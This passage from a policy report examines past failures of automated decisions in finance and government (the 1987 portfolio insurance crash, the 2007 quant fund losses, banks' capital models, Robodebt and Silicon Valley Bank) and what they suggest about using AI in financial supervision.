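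If a simulated AI central bank lent after every 10% fall in a bond's price, it might stop the first panic, but by the fifth round banks might hold twice as many of the bonds because they had come to expect the loans. A single round would make the AI look successful. The authority should therefore repeat the simulation until the banks have learned how the AI behaves, then run it again with different AI models and differently worded instructions. If small changes in wording decide which banks receive help, the AI isn't ready to make that choice, however well it did on average.

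## Past failures of automated decisions

Firms and governments automated important decisions long before today's AI, and economists and official inquiries have studied some of the failures. Unlike simulations, these cases show how human checks fail when real money is at stake. They can't show how often automation fails, because inquiries seldom investigate systems that worked.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

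On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, measured a fall of 31% over the four trading days that ended that Monday. The broader S&P 500 index fell by about 20% on Monday, according to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), and futures on that index, which let investors trade the whole market in one contract, fell by 29%.

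Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which pension funds and other large investors used a computer model to decide how much of their money to keep in shares at each market level. After a 10% fall in the market, an investor following a typical model would sell more than a fifth of its portfolio. That could protect a single fund, but investors were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion this way.

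By Friday 16 October, the market had fallen by about 10%, so under their models the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. The New York Stock Exchange relied on dealers called specialists to buy when others wanted to sell, but together they could buy at most about $3 billion.

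On Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of actual shares. This was only a small part of the selling their models required. Other traders could tell that more forced sales were coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. Banks could exploit a predictable AI supervisor in much the same way.

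Fund managers could overrule the models. Carlson notes that a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". But a manager who ignored the model would have exposed their fund to larger losses without stopping anyone else from selling. Many pension funds had also bought more shares because they expected the strategy to let them sell quickly. The task force called this expectation an "illusion of liquidity".

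The models probably made the crash worse, but they didn't cause all of it. Bad trade figures and a proposed tax change had started the decline, and the London market was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. In the task force's sample of large institutions, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares in New York that day, compared with $1.7 billion for portfolio insurers. The mutual funds were selling because their customers wanted their money back, not because of a formula.

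The next day provided some evidence on trading halts. The New York exchange stopped brokers from using its automated system for their own trades between shares and futures, which normally kept share and futures prices together. Futures then fell by 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, and the task force thought the absence of these trades had contributed greatly to the fall. When the futures exchange suspended trading, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, but it lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures reopened. This supports Danielsson and Uthemann's doubts about halting one market at a time, and the task force's recommendation to halt linked markets together.

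Portfolio insurers used fixed formulas, ran their models only periodically, and traded in batches. A modern AI could learn to take other investors' sales into account. It might then hold back to avoid selling at the bottom, or try to sell before everyone else, as human traders did in 1987.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

Twenty years later, a group of hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost large amounts within three days, while the stock market at first barely moved. Press reports put their losses for the month to that point at 5% to 30%. The funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts to protect themselves from market-wide movements.

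The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The table shows its returns with the minimum borrowing they assumed and with borrowing closer to what they thought funds were using.

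| Date | Return with little borrowing | Return with heavy borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With heavy borrowing, a fund might use $25 million of its own money to support $100 million of purchases and $100 million of bets against other shares. A loss of $2.83 million would cost it 11.3% of its capital. Funds had borrowed more over the years because competition had made the strategy less profitable. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007.

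Khandani and Lo suspect that a large investor had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sales pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings. Many funds had similar holdings because they had built their models from the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. This is an early example of monoculture, although these models were much simpler than modern AI.

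Fund managers and the banks that lent to them were supposed to limit the damage, but they followed their risk limits and cut their positions, which pushed prices further against everyone else. Those who sold on Wednesday and Thursday missed some or all of Friday's rebound. A fund that kept all its positions would have lost less than 2% over the week, even with heavy borrowing, if its lenders had allowed it to keep them. Requiring a person to approve each sale would probably have changed little, since selling was the prudent choice for each fund on its own.

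The risk models had also treated risk as coming from outside the market. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should almost never happen if the model is right. A more likely explanation than bad luck is that the models left out the effect of so many funds selling at once, which is a form of endogenous risk, or risk created within the market.

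This account relies on simulations and indirect evidence, and its details have changed. In a later paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the trouble began in July, with one burst of forced selling on 1 August. They still attributed the losses in the week of 6 August to widespread selling by funds that needed to reduce their borrowing.

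### Banks' own models for setting capital

Supervisors had meanwhile let banks' models influence how much capital each bank had to hold, one of the most important supervisory decisions. From 1996, international rules allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks. The Basel II agreement of 2004 extended this to loans.

The main measure for trading was value at risk, which under these rules meant the loss that a bank was expected to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The bank had to hold at least three times that amount as capital. If its model gave €100 million, it needed €300 million, so it had a strong reason to prefer a defensible model that gave €80 million and reduced the requirement to €240 million.

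Supervisors had to approve each model a bank used to estimate its losses, and could compare the estimates with the bank's later losses. But a model could pass that test throughout a calm period and still badly underestimate losses in a crisis. In the crisis of 2007 and 2008, several large banks lost far more on mortgage securities than was plausible under their models.

Loans provide clearer evidence that the incentive mattered. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that had moved to Basel II. The banks' models underestimated how often companies would default, yet the banks charged those companies higher interest rates. This suggests the people setting the rates knew the loans were riskier than the capital models estimated.

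In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, published the results of a test of how far the trading models differed. It had asked 15 large banks to calculate the capital they would need for identical hypothetical portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Supervisors caused part of the gap by requiring larger safety margins at some banks than at others, but much of it came from the banks' modelling choices. A supervisor who reviewed only one of these models could have approved a figure less than half as large as another bank's for the same risks, though the test doesn't show which figure was right.

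Regulators later limited the models' influence. They made banks include a period of severe market stress in their trading models, and in 2017 they agreed on a floor based on a standard formula. If the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €55 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion once the floor fully applies. The floor can be unfair to a bank whose loans are safe, but it limits how much any bank can gain from an optimistic model.

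These were statistical models, and supervisors could usually inspect their equations. The conflict of interest would remain if banks used more advanced AI, and would also affect the links Danielsson and Uthemann propose between banks' AI and an authority's AI.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients whom the government had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's bank supervisor. The scheme used a simple rule rather than AI and did not involve financial supervision, but it is relevant because a public authority automated decisions that people had to obey.

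Recipients had to report their income every two weeks, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that period. The tax office had only their annual income. The scheme compared the two and often divided the annual figure evenly across the year, a method called income averaging. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* describes.

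Suppose someone is entitled to a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200. For the first half of the year, she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500 in benefits.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule therefore treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was unemployed. That income would have reduced her fortnightly benefit by A$400, to A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated overpayment is A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

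Averaging annual income is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. A mismatch with tax records could reasonably have prompted an official to ask for payslips. The scheme instead treated the average as evidence of a debt and left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If officials had been required to justify each decision, as a supervisor must when it acts against a bank, they would have had to explain why they believed a recipient had earned A$1,000 while unemployed.

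Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. These figures are compatible because not everyone who received a demand paid it. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, possibly because it counts people differently.

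Officials and ministers had many chances to stop the Robodebt scheme. It was already drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, yet the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, The New Daily reports. Some of that advice dated from 2014, before the scheme began. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

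Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called income averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence, in her preface to the report (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in ensuring the scheme was legal. In a sealed chapter, she recommended that the police, the anti-corruption commission and other bodies investigate individuals. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that those investigations are complete and the chapter is now public.

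Nobody had to review the individual notices, so the failure was not automation bias in the usual sense. Many of the people who could have stopped the scheme had been told what was wrong with it. Better software would have calculated the same false debts faster. A language model asked to look for problems might have spotted the flaw, but several lawyers had already spotted it.

### Errors in authorities' own AI work

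No financial authority appears to have published a case of its own AI leading it to make a wrong supervisory decision. Reviewers found factual errors in ASIC's summaries, but those summaries came from a test, not from supervision.

The lack of published errors is weak evidence that supervisors' tools are safe, because many of the tools are new and supervisors usually have to keep their work on individual banks confidential. The FCA's planned incident reports would cover AI failures at firms but not at the FCA itself.

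Some errors also give nobody a reason to complain. If an AI tool leaves a dangerous loan out of a summary, the bank may never know, and would have little reason to object if it did. Even Robodebt, in which hundreds of thousands of people received demands and could see that something was wrong, lasted more than four years.

Authorities could provide better evidence by publishing how many AI outputs they check and how many of those are wrong. The sample would need to be large. If an authority found no errors in 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 errors in 10,000 outputs a year.

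### Silicon Valley Bank and slow human supervision

Human supervisors also make serious mistakes, so the failures of automation should be compared with theirs. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a critical review of its own work the following month.

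The bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. It had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

Supervisors saw many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors issued six findings about its liquidity management in November 2021. In 2022, they downgraded its management and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not issued it more than seven months later. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. It also blamed weaker rules and a culture that pushed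 supervisors to gather more evidence before acting.

When the bank's calculations showed too much interest rate risk in 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The measured risk fell, but the bank's bonds were just as exposed to rising rates. A supervisor's AI would have missed the change if it read only the final figure, but might have flagged it if it compared successive versions of the model.

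The bank's supervisors already had plenty of warnings, so more would not necessarily have saved it. They waited too long to act on what they knew, whereas Robodebt demanded money on far too little evidence. The supervisors' delay also affected mainly one bank and its customers, at least at first, while Robodebt repeated its error across hundreds of thousands of people. But an automated system can act on the first day a bank crosses a limit, without waiting for colleagues to agree.

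US law already requires supervisors to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's official capital never fell that far before the run, so even an instant automatic rule based on that figure would not have triggered any action. Accounting rules let the bank leave out about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it said it would hold until they matured.

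An authority could instead automate the deadline and leave the judgement to people. Suppose a bank had to stop growing if a serious liquidity finding stayed open for six months, unless a named official explained in writing why it should be allowed to continue. For the findings of November 2021, that deadline would have come in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed. That might have been too late to prevent the losses, since the bank had already bought most of the bonds. The rule would also sometimes restrict a bank that was fixing its problems properly. But it would have required supervisors to justify waiting in 2022, when they were still looking for enough reasons to act.
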